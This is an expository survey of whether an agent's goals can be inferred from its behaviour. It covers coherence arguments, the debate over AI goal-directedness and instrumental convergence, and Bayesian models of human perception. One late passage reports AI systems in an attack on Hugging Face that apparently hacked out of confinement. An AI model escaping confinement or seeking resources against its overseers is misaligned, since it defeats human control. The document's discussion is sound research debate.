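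One possible assumption is that an agent's internal reasoning is relevant to what it wants. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. Her call has at least two possible explanations. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. If she were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. But brains have no labelled variables, and even in a program we would have to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it.

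Even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism may not be enough to determine its goal. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses another. The agent may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides it. It may want to press the second, and the switch frees it to do so. Or the switch may change what it wants. The agent's program is fully known, but nothing in it favours one of these accounts over the others.

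Armstrong and a commenter on his post disagree about how many assumptions would be enough. The commenter points out that simple cases exclude a great many rewards. Someone who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself presumably prefers the sandwich, which is enough to reject the zero reward and the fully opposite one. Armstrong agrees that any particular bad reward is easy to exclude, but replies that many other wrong rewards are simpler than the right one, and that an observer who excluded them all would in effect have written the right one by hand. The commenter expects a modest set of constraints to leave mostly harmless rewards, but neither of them has shown how many constraints are needed.

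People can supply some of the assumptions themselves. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck paid subjects to report which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Subjects whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed were given a chance to reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule, which is evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's later programme, which starts from "partial preferences", simple comparisons a person makes within their own picture of a situation. The programme sorts these into levels, with preferences about preferences above ordinary ones,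 and combines them from the top down into a single utility function. A different rule for combining them could give the same person a different utility function.

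## The dispute over coherence arguments and AI goals

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have argued that any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Their *coherence arguments* start from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values for nothing in return.

### Three pennies a round

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Suppose she has a slice with mushrooms and will pay a penny to swap any slice for one she prefers. She pays a penny to switch to pineapple, another to switch to onions, and a third to switch back to mushrooms. She now has the same kind of slice she started with and three pennies fewer, and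 the cycle can repeat. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign mushrooms a higher number than onions, onions a higher number than pineapple, and pineapple a higher number than mushrooms.

For choices under uncertainty, the central result is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, such as a 50% chance of onions and a 50% chance of pineapple, and has four axioms:

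- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers $L$ to $M$ and $M$ to $N$ also prefers $L$ to $N$.
- Continuity: if $L$ is better than $M$ and $M$ is better than $N$, some gamble between $L$ and $N$ is exactly as good as $M$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

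An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent prefers one lottery to another if and only if its expected utility is higher:

$$L \succ M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) > \sum_i q_i\,u(o_i)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that $L$ and $M$ give to outcome $o_i$. The function is unique except for its scale and zero point.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, regards the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Listing an agent's choices between every pair of ten outcomes takes 45 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to determine its choices between the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, and the theorem does not restrict what those numbers are.

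Suppose an AI system is much more capable than we are. If we could spot an inconsistency that left it worse off, so could the system, and it would presumably correct the inconsistency if the benefit outweighed the effort. It should therefore look to us like an expected-utility maximizer. Many people consider such maximizers dangerous, partly because the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would have reasons to acquire resources and protect themselves, since both help with almost any goal. This idea is now known as *instrumental convergence*.

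The money pump does not by itself establish the axioms. Suppose the diner refuses any slice that she likes less than one she has already given up. She pays a penny for the pineapple but then declines the onions, because she gave up mushrooms and prefers them to onions. Her preferences are still circular, but she has lost only one penny and has a slice she prefers to her original one. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) also points out that some of the theorems cited in these arguments do not concern preferences. *Dutch book* arguments, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, limit only how strongly an agent may believe things.

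### Shah's reply

A different objection applies even to an agent that satisfies every axiom. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah points out that the outcomes in the theorem can be whole histories of the world, including everything the agent has done. The interpreter can then apply the indicator reward to histories, giving one unit for each prescribed action. Every policy maximizes some utility function of this kind, so we cannot predict what a system will do just from knowing that it maximizes one. A LessWrong reader had earlier named this the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole.

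The construction must be changed if an agent can end its own run. A policy that ends the run immediately receives one unit of reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that refuses once and follows the policy from then on can receive nothing now but 9 units in discounted future reward. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction therefore recommended giving no reward after the agent first departs from the policy.

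Shah gives three examples of agents that we would not ordinarily say have goals: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All three maximize some utility function, and nobody can exploit them in any obvious way. If a trader offers the robot a slice of pizza, for example, it just twitches. The robot could even be intelligent, with an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a fact about engineers that does not follow from the theorem.

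The danger does not follow from the theorem either. People often worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe, but a small mistake is alarming only if the function describes a broad goal and the mistake concerns something important. Shah observes that a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others could be slightly wrong by giving 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe.

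Shah later added that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a universe without chance, where the AI can predict everything perfectly. That universe has no lotteries to choose between, so the only part of the theorem that still applies is transitivity, which means that if an AI prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Shah argued that it would be strange if we could infer human extinction from this alone.

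Shah's conclusion is narrower than many readers have thought. The post doesn't rule out that people will build AI systems with goals, and Shah thinks they probably will. Shah also expects a system with an explicit utility function to behave as if it had a goal most of the time, because a function that somebody could write down would have to be fairly simple.

### Three cells

A small example shows how much depends on what the utility function may refer to. Three cells, A, B and C, form a ring. At each step the agent can stay where it is or move on to the next cell, and it always moves on. An observer wants to know whether any reward function, with discount factor $\gamma$, makes this circling optimal.

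Suppose first that the reward depends only on the cell the agent is in. If $V_A$, $V_B$ and $V_C$ are the values of circling from each cell, then

$$V_A = r_A + \gamma V_B,\qquad V_B = r_B + \gamma V_C,\qquad V_C = r_C + \gamma V_A$$

In cell A, moving on is at least as good as staying only if $V_B \ge V_A$; in B, only if $V_C \ge V_B$; and in C, only if $V_A \ge V_C$. These inequalities form a cycle, like the diner's preferences, so all three values must be equal. Each reward is $(1-\gamma)$ times this common value, so the rewards must be equal too. Like the agent that always switched rooms, this one acts optimally only if it is indifferent between the places it visits.

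No reward that depends only on the current cell makes circling uniquely optimal. For example, suppose cell A gives a reward of 1, the other cells give 0, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Circling from A then has a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9^3)$, or about 3.69, while staying in A has a return of 10.

But if the reward may depend on the move, the observer can assign a reward of 1 to moving and 0 to staying. Circling then earns a total of 10, and each step spent standing still lowers that total. A commenter on Shah's post suggested another version, where the agent likes B best at the first step, C at the second, A at the third, and so on, so that an agent that pays to go round the ring is getting what it wants.

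Restricting rewards to states does not solve the problem, because an interpreter can include the agent's history in the state. Suppose the agent carries a counter of its moves, and its reward at each step is the number on the counter. This reward depends only on the present state. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the counter starting at zero, circling has a discounted return of 90, and a single pause lowers every later reward by one. Another commenter therefore suggested considering only states that contain no log of the agent's actions. Shah doubted that using world states would save the argument unless the states were very coarse and included only features that people care about.

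### When two outcomes are the same

Philosophers had this argument before AI researchers did. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome discusses Maurice, whose preferences seem circular. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly.

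Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome, which is pleasant, is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains, which is shameful. With four outcomes instead of three, he has a consistent ranking: home without the shame, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home with the shame.

Anyone can use the same defence. James Dreier, in *Rational preference* (1996), a paper on decision theory as an account of practical rationality, warns that describing outcomes this finely threatens to make the axioms trivial. If a woman takes X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday, her choices can still be called consistent, because the Y she chose on Tuesday was not quite the Y she refused on Monday, since the day was different. Some of the preferences that would expose an inconsistency can never show up in behaviour. Maurice can't choose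 between staying at home with the mountains on offer and staying at home without them, because the mountains can't be both on offer and not on offer when he chooses.

Shah later found Dreier's paper and said it contained basically all the technical content of the 2018 post. Dreier also thinks it is misleading to tell people to maximize expected utility, because anyone who obeys the axioms already does so and anyone who breaks them has no utility function to maximize. He prefers the advice "Attend to the Axioms!"

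Broome responds by limiting which outcomes may count as different. Two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice could be such a difference, so Maurice's choices may be consistent. If he had said that Rome is different on a Wednesday, but could give no reason to care about the day, the two visits would count as one outcome and his choices would be inconsistent. With this limit, the transitivity axiom can rule out some choices, but applying it requires a theory of what it is rational to care about. That theory could be wrong about an AI, whose reasons might be unlike ours.

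Dreier prefers to ask the person which outcomes they distinguish. If Maurice sees no difference between the two ways of staying at home and still chooses in a circle, his preferences are inconsistent by his own standards. Shah took this as close to an admission that behaviour alone cannot reveal inconsistency. For an AI system, the method would require a trustworthy report of which outcomes it distinguishes, or a way to read this from its internal workings.

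Commenters have proposed limits that don't refer to rationality. One would treat two histories as the same outcome if no optimizing process within our reach is likely to distinguish them. Nobody is likely to care about the exact order in which a robot twitches, so all the orders would count as one outcome. The robot could still be maximizing utility through indifference, but if it valued the electricity its twitching used, it would be wasting that electricity. Another commenter would let utility depend on history only in proportion to time, so that an agent that prefers an hour in cell A to an hour in cell B must also prefer ten hours in A to ten hours in B. This rules out the agent with changing tastes for the three cells. Shah replied that the second proposal relies on an intuition about what AI systems will be like, which is the reliance the post was meant to expose.

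### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, grants that a coherent agent could in principle do anything. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not fallen for a money pump, because she may have wanted to see Paris. The twitching robot might likewise have preferences over whole histories. But Grace thinks the important question is whether coherence arguments make goal-directed behaviour more probable, which they can do without logically implying it.

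Grace describes two main ways the arguments could affect a real system. An agent that notices it is losing things it values has an incentive to change its preferences. The processes that produce agents, such as deliberate design and selection for success, similarly tend to favour agents that lose less. Suppose a company's purchasing program pays \$3 for an hour of computing from one supplier while refusing the same hour at \$2 from another. The program might correct this itself, or its developers might notice the bill and fix it, without anyone having proved a theorem. Either way, the program gets more computing for the same money.

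This is a good reason to expect some agents to become more consistent. It applies less obviously to the twitching robot, which has nothing to lose. Shah replied that the argument explains how an agent that weakly has goals might come to have them strongly, which he called interesting, but he thought the earlier step from "intelligent" to "weakly has goals" was weak. Grace answered that the pressure will work on some agents in a mixed population, so the population as a whole should shift towards having goals. If 40 out of 100 designs weakly have goals and the pressure makes half of these more strongly goal-directed, 20 designs change in that direction even if the other 60 stay the same.

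The size of the shift depends on how agents resolve their inconsistencies. The diner can become coherent by giving up one of her three preferences, in which case she will stop paying for the swaps, or by deciding that she enjoys variety, in which case she will keep paying. Designers will push towards the first resolution only if they care about the pennies and gain nothing from the swaps.

A claim about probability also requires a view of which utility functions are likely. Alex Turner proved results for reward functions that give each state an independently drawn random reward. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, the best policy for most of these functions is to move towards states from which it can reach more final states. Twitching or doing nothing is optimal for some reward functions, but not for typical ones. The conclusion changes if we instead draw the utility function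 at random over complete histories of actions and observations. For the left-turning machine at ten junctions, each of the 1,024 sequences of turns is then equally likely to score highest, and most of those sequences do not look like the pursuit of anything. Turner's results therefore support instrumental convergence more strongly the more an AI's actual goals resemble random rewards on states.

### The setting of the theorem

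Vanessa Kosoy, whose measure of an agent's intelligence used description length, thinks Shah attributed the wrong claim to Yudkowsky. Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected-utility maximizer, so expected utility is the right mathematics for studying such agents. Shah's examples are not counterexamples to this claim, because they are not goal-directed agents. However, Kosoy agrees that the claim is empty without further constraints, and concludes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's setting is not good enough for studying goals and that researchers should look for a better one.

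One constraint Kosoy mentions is to consider only *instrumental reward functions*, which can treat two pasts differently only if they affect what the agent could observe in future. If the left-turning machine's tenth and eleventh junctions look alike and lead to the same kinds of places, such a reward function cannot favour left at one and right at the other. It can still favour left turns in general, so the constraint alone does not rule out a preference for twitching. Kosoy also disagrees with Shah about what follows for AI safety, at least as Kosoy read the post. Shah suggested that we might avoid some dangers by building systems that are not goal-directed, while Kosoy thinks we probably need powerful goal-directed systems to protect us from other people's. In reply, Shah denied thinking that we should give up goal-directedness altogether.

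Richard Ngo's criticism is more basic, because it concerns what it would mean for a real agent to be coherent. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, coherence is a property of an agent's preferences at one moment. The choices are hypothetical, the outcomes are mutually exclusive and the agent knows every probability. Yudkowsky's argument is instead about the observed behaviour, over time, of agents with imperfect information. If the diner buys pineapple on Monday and onions on Tuesday, she may have changed her mind, learned something about the pineapple or wanted variety, and none of these is inconsistent in the theorem's sense.

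Ngo made a related objection to Grace, saying that a stronger argument that AI systems will become coherent would not help until somebody explains what a coherent real-world agent is. Grace had described a preference roughly as whatever tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Ngo sympathized, since cognitive science does not yet offer a better definition, but pointed out that this one still derives preferences from behaviour and is therefore open to Shah's original criticism. The behavioural definition leaves out anything inside the agent that would make "it wants to be in cell B" true and "it wants to move" false when both fit what it does.

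Another critic thought Shah's claim that all behaviour can be rationalized was misleading, because it holds only if we choose an uninteresting notion of resources and outcomes. With an ordinary notion, the critic argued, the theorems should yield non-trivial predictions even about an *E. coli* bacterium that spends energy swimming in search of food. If those predictions turned out to be false, we would learn something about bacteria. The critic added that Shah's trick works less well if we know everything the system would do in situations that do not arise.

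Shah conceded that calling an agent an expected-utility maximizer is a substantive claim if we know its counterfactual behaviour. He also agreed that the theorems have content once someone studies a particular system and decides what counts as a resource. He still objected to arguments about future AI that assume only that it will be intelligent, because they include no information about its counterfactual behaviour.

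The concession holds only if an outcome counts as the same whatever the alternative was. The utility function in Shah's post fits every policy, and a policy already covers situations that never arise, so even a complete list of what the agent would do after each possible history cannot refute the claim that it maximizes some utility function. Choices among fixed outcomes, however, can be inconsistent with every utility function on those outcomes. Suppose an experimenter could offer the agent in the three cells a permanent home in one of two cells, and found that it would choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. No utility function on the three homes fits these choices. But an interpreter can still find one, as Maurice did, by counting "A when C was the alternative" as a different home from "A when B was the alternative".

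### Training that grades outcomes

In 2026 Yudkowsky commented on Shah's post, saying it completely missed how the argument works. He argued that in *reinforcement learning*, where an AI system learns from rewards, almost any environment bases those rewards on later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles score lower. Evolution also selects against such strategies, which is why animals mostly behave as if they had ranked desires. An agent could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would "crush out" such preferences.

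The three-cell example shows how this could work. Suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for each step in cell A, and the agent begins by circling because it prefers to move. It earns 3.69 by circling but could earn 10 by staying in A. A training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns more reward will tend to make the agent stay in A, however strong its initial preference for moving.

A commenter under the same post accepted all this but said that the argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes are what matters to the agent, which needs a supporting reason. The second is that, if so, a highly competent agent will acquire resources and resist interference. Shah's point was that we cannot leave out the first part, and Yudkowsky's comment gives a reason for it: developers train AI systems on outcomes. They already do so in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, where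 a program checks whether the system's answer or finished work is right. The commenter considered this argument valid and very strongly expected, by default, that powerful AI systems would care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, which matters for anyone trying to build a safe system.

Part of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" means. A third commenter said the term has always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's about training, and accused critics of defining it narrowly to make it easy to attack. The person who wrote the two-part reply answered that the term normally covers claims about what effective agents look like, not predictions about how companies will train their systems. Either usage is workable, but the argument has to include the premise about training, because Shah's three agents show that the conclusion does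 not follow without it.

One of the same two commenters imagined a class of high-school students playing a pretend stock market. The students do not care about making money and want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers, such as 666. The market would then be full of easy profits that nobody takes. The commenter used this example to argue that coherence depends on what the participants want. The other commenter replied that students who trade for funny numbers would soon run out of money, so those who trade coherently would dominate the market. In the second commenter's view, markets push towards coherence even if nobody in them is interested in being coherent.

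That reply is right about a market where losses accumulate and traders can go broke. But if the teacher gave every student the same pretend money each morning, the pranksters could continue all term. Training likewise removes a preference only to the extent that acting on it lowers reward. If the trainer graded the number of moves instead of the cell, training would make the circling agent circle more reliably. If cells A, B and C all gave the same reward, training would not select against a taste for moving, and that taste could later affect what the agent did in a building where the rooms differed. How often a strange preference lowers reward in training is an empirical question about the tasks and the grading.

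*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the technical difficulty of aligning AI, lists three apparent disagreements with Yudkowsky that leave its author less pessimistic than he is. One is about consequentialist preferences, meaning preferences about what eventually happens. The other two are about the analogy with evolution and how narrow a target a safe system would have to hit.

Yudkowsky's own evidence was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He argued that the attack succeeded because the AI systems had not formed arbitrary preferences over histories, which would have left them too incoherent to hack their way out of confinement. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes how people have applied instrumental convergence to this attack and suggests that the idea may be too murky to have made any meaningful prediction about the real world. The attack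 is evidence that training can produce systems that work towards an outcome through many steps, but it does not show whether these systems were acting on an assigned task or a general drive for resources, because hacking out of confinement can serve either.

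## Priors fitted to human perception and to neural networks

Psychologists have ascribed priors to people for decades, often to explain people's errors. In a Bayesian model of perception, the observer combines a noisy sensory measurement with a prior to form a best guess about what is there. The prior shifts the guess from the measurement towards what the observer expected. This biases individual judgements, but if the prior matches the world, the guesses are more accurate on average than the measurements.

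The prior, the noise and the loss function are all adjustable in such a model. In the plumber's problem, the loss and the lamp's reliability were given, so an interpreter could choose only the prior, but a researcher studying perception may know none of the three.

### Why faint patterns seem to move slowly

A moving pattern usually appears slower at low contrast than at high contrast. In 2002 Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this by a prior that favours slow speeds. Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, so the observer relies more on the prior and the estimated speed drops. They connected the effect with drivers' tendency to speed up in fog. According to the review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, the same prior reproduces several illusions about the direction of movement. This supports the prior, because fitting one prior to many illusions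 is harder than fitting a separate prior to each.

Nobody had measured this prior or the noise directly. In *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, Stocker and Simoncelli (2006) tried to infer both from behaviour. Five people looked at a cross while two striped patterns drifted on either side of it for one second, then pressed a button to show which had seemed faster. The patterns differed in contrast and speed. Each person completed 80 trials for each of 72 combinations of conditions.

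On a roughly logarithmic scale of speed, the model gives the average and the variance of the estimate $\hat v$ when the true speed is $v$:

$$E[\hat v] \approx v + a\sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat v] \approx \sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, and $a$ is the slope of the logarithm of the prior at $v$, which is negative if slower speeds are more probable. An observer with $a = -0.4$ and $\sigma = 1$ has the same bias, −0.4, as one with $a = -0.1$ and $\sigma = 2$. But the second observer's estimates vary twice as much, so that observer needs a larger difference in speed to tell two patterns apart. Both the bias and the noise can therefore be estimated from the button presses. The speeds at which two patterns seem equally fast give the bias, and the smallest difference that a person can reliably detect gives the noise.

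For all five people, the fitted prior was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell steadily as speed increased. The fitted noise was lower at higher contrast. With 18 adjustable numbers per person, the model did nearly as well as a separate curve for each condition, which took 144. It needed fewer numbers because the same slope of the prior has to account for the bias at every contrast. If lowering the contrast doubles the noise, the bias must become four times as large.

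Earlier Bayesian models used a bell-shaped prior and fitted significantly worse, in one person's case not much better than random guessing. But Stocker and Simoncelli left the shape of their own prior open. They acknowledge that if faint patterns had seemed faster at high speeds, a prior that rises at high speeds would have fitted that too. Their data could therefore count against a bell-shaped prior, or against a prior for slow speeds, much more easily than against the claim that people have some prior.

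### Just-so stories

Bowers and Davis drew on this admission in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. Other experimenters had found that people often overestimate the speed of faint patterns that move fast, and the proposed remedy was a new prior motivated only by the data. Weiss and colleagues had also conceded that they had no direct evidence for the slow-speed prior. Bowers and Davis argue that this is typical, and that researchers can alter the prior, the noise or the utility function after seeing the results, so almost any behaviour comes out as nearly optimal.

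Bowers and Davis's clearest example comes from football. Goalkeepers save the most penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they nearly always jump early. Kickers usually shoot low, although they score most often with high shots to the corners. Bar-Eli, Azar and Lurie proposed in 2009 that both are optimizing something else, because a goalkeeper feels worse about a goal if he stood still, and a kicker feels worse about missing the net than about a save. Bowers and Davis admit that this is plausible. But if goalkeepers had waited and kickers had aimed high, researchers would have called that behaviour optimal too, using a utility function that counted only goals.

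Matt Jones and Bradley Love had published a related criticism in 2011, aimed at what they called "Bayesian fundamentalism".

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), Griffiths, Chater and colleagues reply that the critics have mistaken the purpose of the models. Bayesian modellers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. They propose a problem that people might be solving, work out its best solution, and compare that with what people do. If the two match, the problem may explain the behaviour. A model's content is therefore its assumptions about the problem, which an experiment can contradict.

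Griffiths and colleagues also distinguish a model, which makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, from a framework for building models. Experiments can refute a model but not a framework. A single observation can't refute the germ theory of disease or natural selection either, and scientists judge such frameworks by whether they keep producing models whose new predictions succeed. Griffiths and colleagues think rival approaches have just as many free parameters. A neural network model of reading, for example, involves choices about its architecture, learning rule and training set, which are less visible than a prior that the modeller has to write down.

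The reply is right about models and frameworks, but it concedes a lot. If "people are Bayesian" is only a framework, a good fit by one model does not support it, and nobody should report the fit as a discovery that people are nearly optimal. Some researchers had made such claims. Bowers and Davis quote a 2006 paper by Chater and others, which found it increasingly plausible that human cognition in core domains "approaches an optimal level of performance". Griffiths and colleagues accept that anyone who claims optimality needs strong constraints on the assumptions. The broad claim has not become easier to test since. Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, point out that even a rule of thumb that uses only one cue counts as Bayesian inference under an extreme prior.

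### One bias, two priors

The dispute is easier to judge in a case with numbers. A dot flashes on a screen, and a person points to where it was. Suppose that her prior is a normal distribution around the centre with a spread (standard deviation) of $\tau$ centimetres, that her measurement $m$ has normal noise with a spread of $\sigma$, and that her loss is the squared error. Her best estimate is then

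$$\hat s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,m$$

If she points, on average, to 0.8 times the true distance from the centre, that factor determines only the ratio of the prior's spread to the noise. A prior spread of 2 with a noise of 1 fits, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and so does a prior spread of 4 with a noise of 2, because 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8.

| | Prior spread 2, noise 1 | Prior spread 4, noise 2 |
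|---|---|---|
| Factor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spread of her estimates for the same dot | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Factor if the noise doubles | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Factor if the experimenter adds noise with a variance of 3 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Measuring the noise separately settles which pair is right. The experimenter can flash the same dot many times and see how much a participant's estimates vary, or ask the participant which of two dots was further to the left. Adding a known amount of noise, for instance by jittering the dot, also distinguishes the pairs.

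Doubling the noise tests the two pairs' shared assumption that she has a fixed prior of this kind, although it cannot distinguish between the pairs. If the assumption is right, her factor must fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If it stays at 0.8, both pairs are wrong, unless the interpreter may also say that her prior became twice as wide when the noise doubled.

In practice the estimates also vary because hands are unsteady. Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, simulated people reproducing short time intervals and then tried to recover the simulated parameters. In the basic design, the fit could trade off sensory noise against motor noise, and the recovered values were wrong. The prior and noise recovered from their simulation of the speed experiment were fairly robust.

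### Transfer tests

Good performance is weak evidence for a Bayesian model, even when all the model's numbers are right. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) show that a process with little resemblance to Bayesian decision theory can combine perceptual cues almost optimally. They recommend *transfer* tests, in which a person meets a new task in a familiar environment, or a familiar task in a new environment, and cannot learn the answer by practice.

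Suppose the person at the screen practises with red dots, which are sharp and lie near the centre, and blue dots, which are blurred and widely scattered. If the prior spread and noise are 2 and 1 for red dots and 4 and 4 for blue ones, her factors should be 0.8 and 0.5. She could reach these without any prior, by learning through trial and error how far to shift each colour towards the centre. The experimenter then blurs the red dots and sharpens the blue ones. The Bayesian model predicts factors of 0.2 for red and 0.94 for blue from the first trial. Someone who had learned only the two old factors would have no reason to produce the new ones.

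Xue and Rahnev suggest a larger design on the same principle, with four priors, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast. A model would have to account for all 64 combinations with the same few parameters.

### Trading the prior against the loss

The loss function adds another ambiguity. A Bayesian observer chooses the estimate that minimizes the sum, over all possible stimuli, of the prior times the likelihood of the measurement times the loss. As Acerbi and colleagues note, only the product matters, so a person who thinks dots on the right are twice as probable will point to the same places as a person who thinks errors about those dots are twice as bad. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, study similar confusions in movement tasks, where the loss can also include effort. For example, someone whose throws fall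 short may believe the target is near or may dislike throwing hard.

Experimenters can limit this freedom by paying people for accuracy according to a stated rule, though the payment may not be all that people care about. Hahn, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception*, worked out when behaviour alone is enough. They consider losses equal to the size of the error raised to a power $p$, so that $p=2$ is the squared error. Let $J(\theta)$ be the precision with which the senses encode a stimulus $\theta$ (technically, its Fisher information). If all trials have the same small amount of noise, an observer with prior $\pi_1$ and power $p_1$ is indistinguishable from one with power $p_2$ and the prior

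$$\pi_2(\theta) \propto \pi_1(\theta)\, J(\theta)^{(p_2-p_1)/4}$$

Suppose the precision is four times as high for vertical lines as for diagonal ones. Then an observer with a squared-error loss who thinks all directions are equally common behaves like one with $p=4$ who thinks vertical lines are twice as common as diagonal ones. More trials of the same kind would not help to tell the two observers apart.

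Varying the noise usually helps, because the two observers' biases change differently. Hahn and colleagues prove that with several small levels of noise and enough trials, an experimenter can usually recover the prior, the precision and the power together. The experimenter needs to know only that the noise levels differ, not how large each one is, so it is enough to vary the stimulus's duration or contrast.

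Another way to constrain the model is to measure the prior outside the laboratory. Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum did this in 2006 when they studied people's predictions about everyday quantities. They collected the actual distributions of those quantities and derived the model's predictions from them, so they could not adjust the priors to fit people's answers. The prior for speed is difficult to measure this way because the speed of an image on the retina depends on how the eyes, head and body move. Stocker and Simoncelli give this as a reason for inferring the prior from behaviour.

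### The slow-speed prior under test

Later experiments tested the slow-speed prior's predictions. If people see faint patterns as slow because the measurements are unreliable, then making the measurements unreliable in some other way should also make the patterns look slower. *But Still It Moves* describes an experiment that reduced reliability without changing the contrast. The results favoured the rival hypothesis that people have learned how speed and contrast go together in natural images, under which only a change in contrast should matter.

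In *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026) tested the assumption that low contrast adds noise. They showed people two patterns in turn, one with a fixed speed and one with an adjustable speed. When one pattern is faint and the other clear, the total noise is the same whichever is adjustable, so the smallest detectable difference should also be the same. It was larger when the adjustable pattern was the faint one. Yu and colleagues suggest that low contrast makes perceived speed rise less steeply with actual speed, without necessarily adding noise.

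Their argument works against a prior that shifts all estimates by about the same amount. A bell-shaped prior instead multiplies the estimate by a factor, as in the dot example, which is smaller when the noise is greater. Perceived speed then rises less steeply for faint patterns, which can produce the same asymmetry. A defender could therefore return to a bell-shaped prior, although it fitted badly in 2006.

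The evidence on high speeds is also mixed. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014), in *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, found that among low-contrast patterns the effect of contrast was weaker at 8 and 12 degrees per second than at lower speeds. A prior that levels off could explain a weaker effect, but a reversed effect would require a prior that rises. Such a prior would mean that people expect very fast objects more than moderately fast ones, which measurements of the environment could contradict.

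### Neural networks as Bayesian observers

Some neuroscientists make a much broader claim. *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* cites the complete class theorem in support of the idea that any neural network whose internal states minimize a common cost function can be read as performing Bayesian inference. The "free energy" in the title is a quantity from statistics,

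$$F = E_Q\big[\ln Q(s) - \ln P(o,s)\big]$$

where $o$ is what the network receives, $s$ is the hidden cause of it, $P$ is a model of how causes produce inputs, including a prior over the causes, and $Q$ is a set of beliefs about $s$. $F$ is lowest when $Q$ is what Bayes' rule would give. To read a network as Bayesian, one writes down the cost that its activity and connections minimize, then looks for a $P$ that makes $F$ equal to that cost.

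The condition about a common cost excludes some networks. A network whose activity cycles forever under a constant input can't be steadily reducing any fixed cost, because the cost would have to fall throughout the cycle and still return to its starting value. For networks that meet the condition, the theorem guarantees only that some $P$ exists, without identifying it.

For one family of networks, researchers have worked out the $P$. The activity $x$ of each neuron lies between 0 and 1 and changes according to

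$$\dot x \propto -\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + Wo + h$$

where $W$ contains the connection strengths and $h$ the firing thresholds. The activity settles when its log odds equal $Wo+h$. Bayes' rule has the same form if the causes and inputs are all either present or absent, since the log odds of a cause are then a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. So one can read $x$ as the probability of a cause, $W$ as the strength of the evidence, and $h$ as a mixture of the prior and the evidence from absent inputs.

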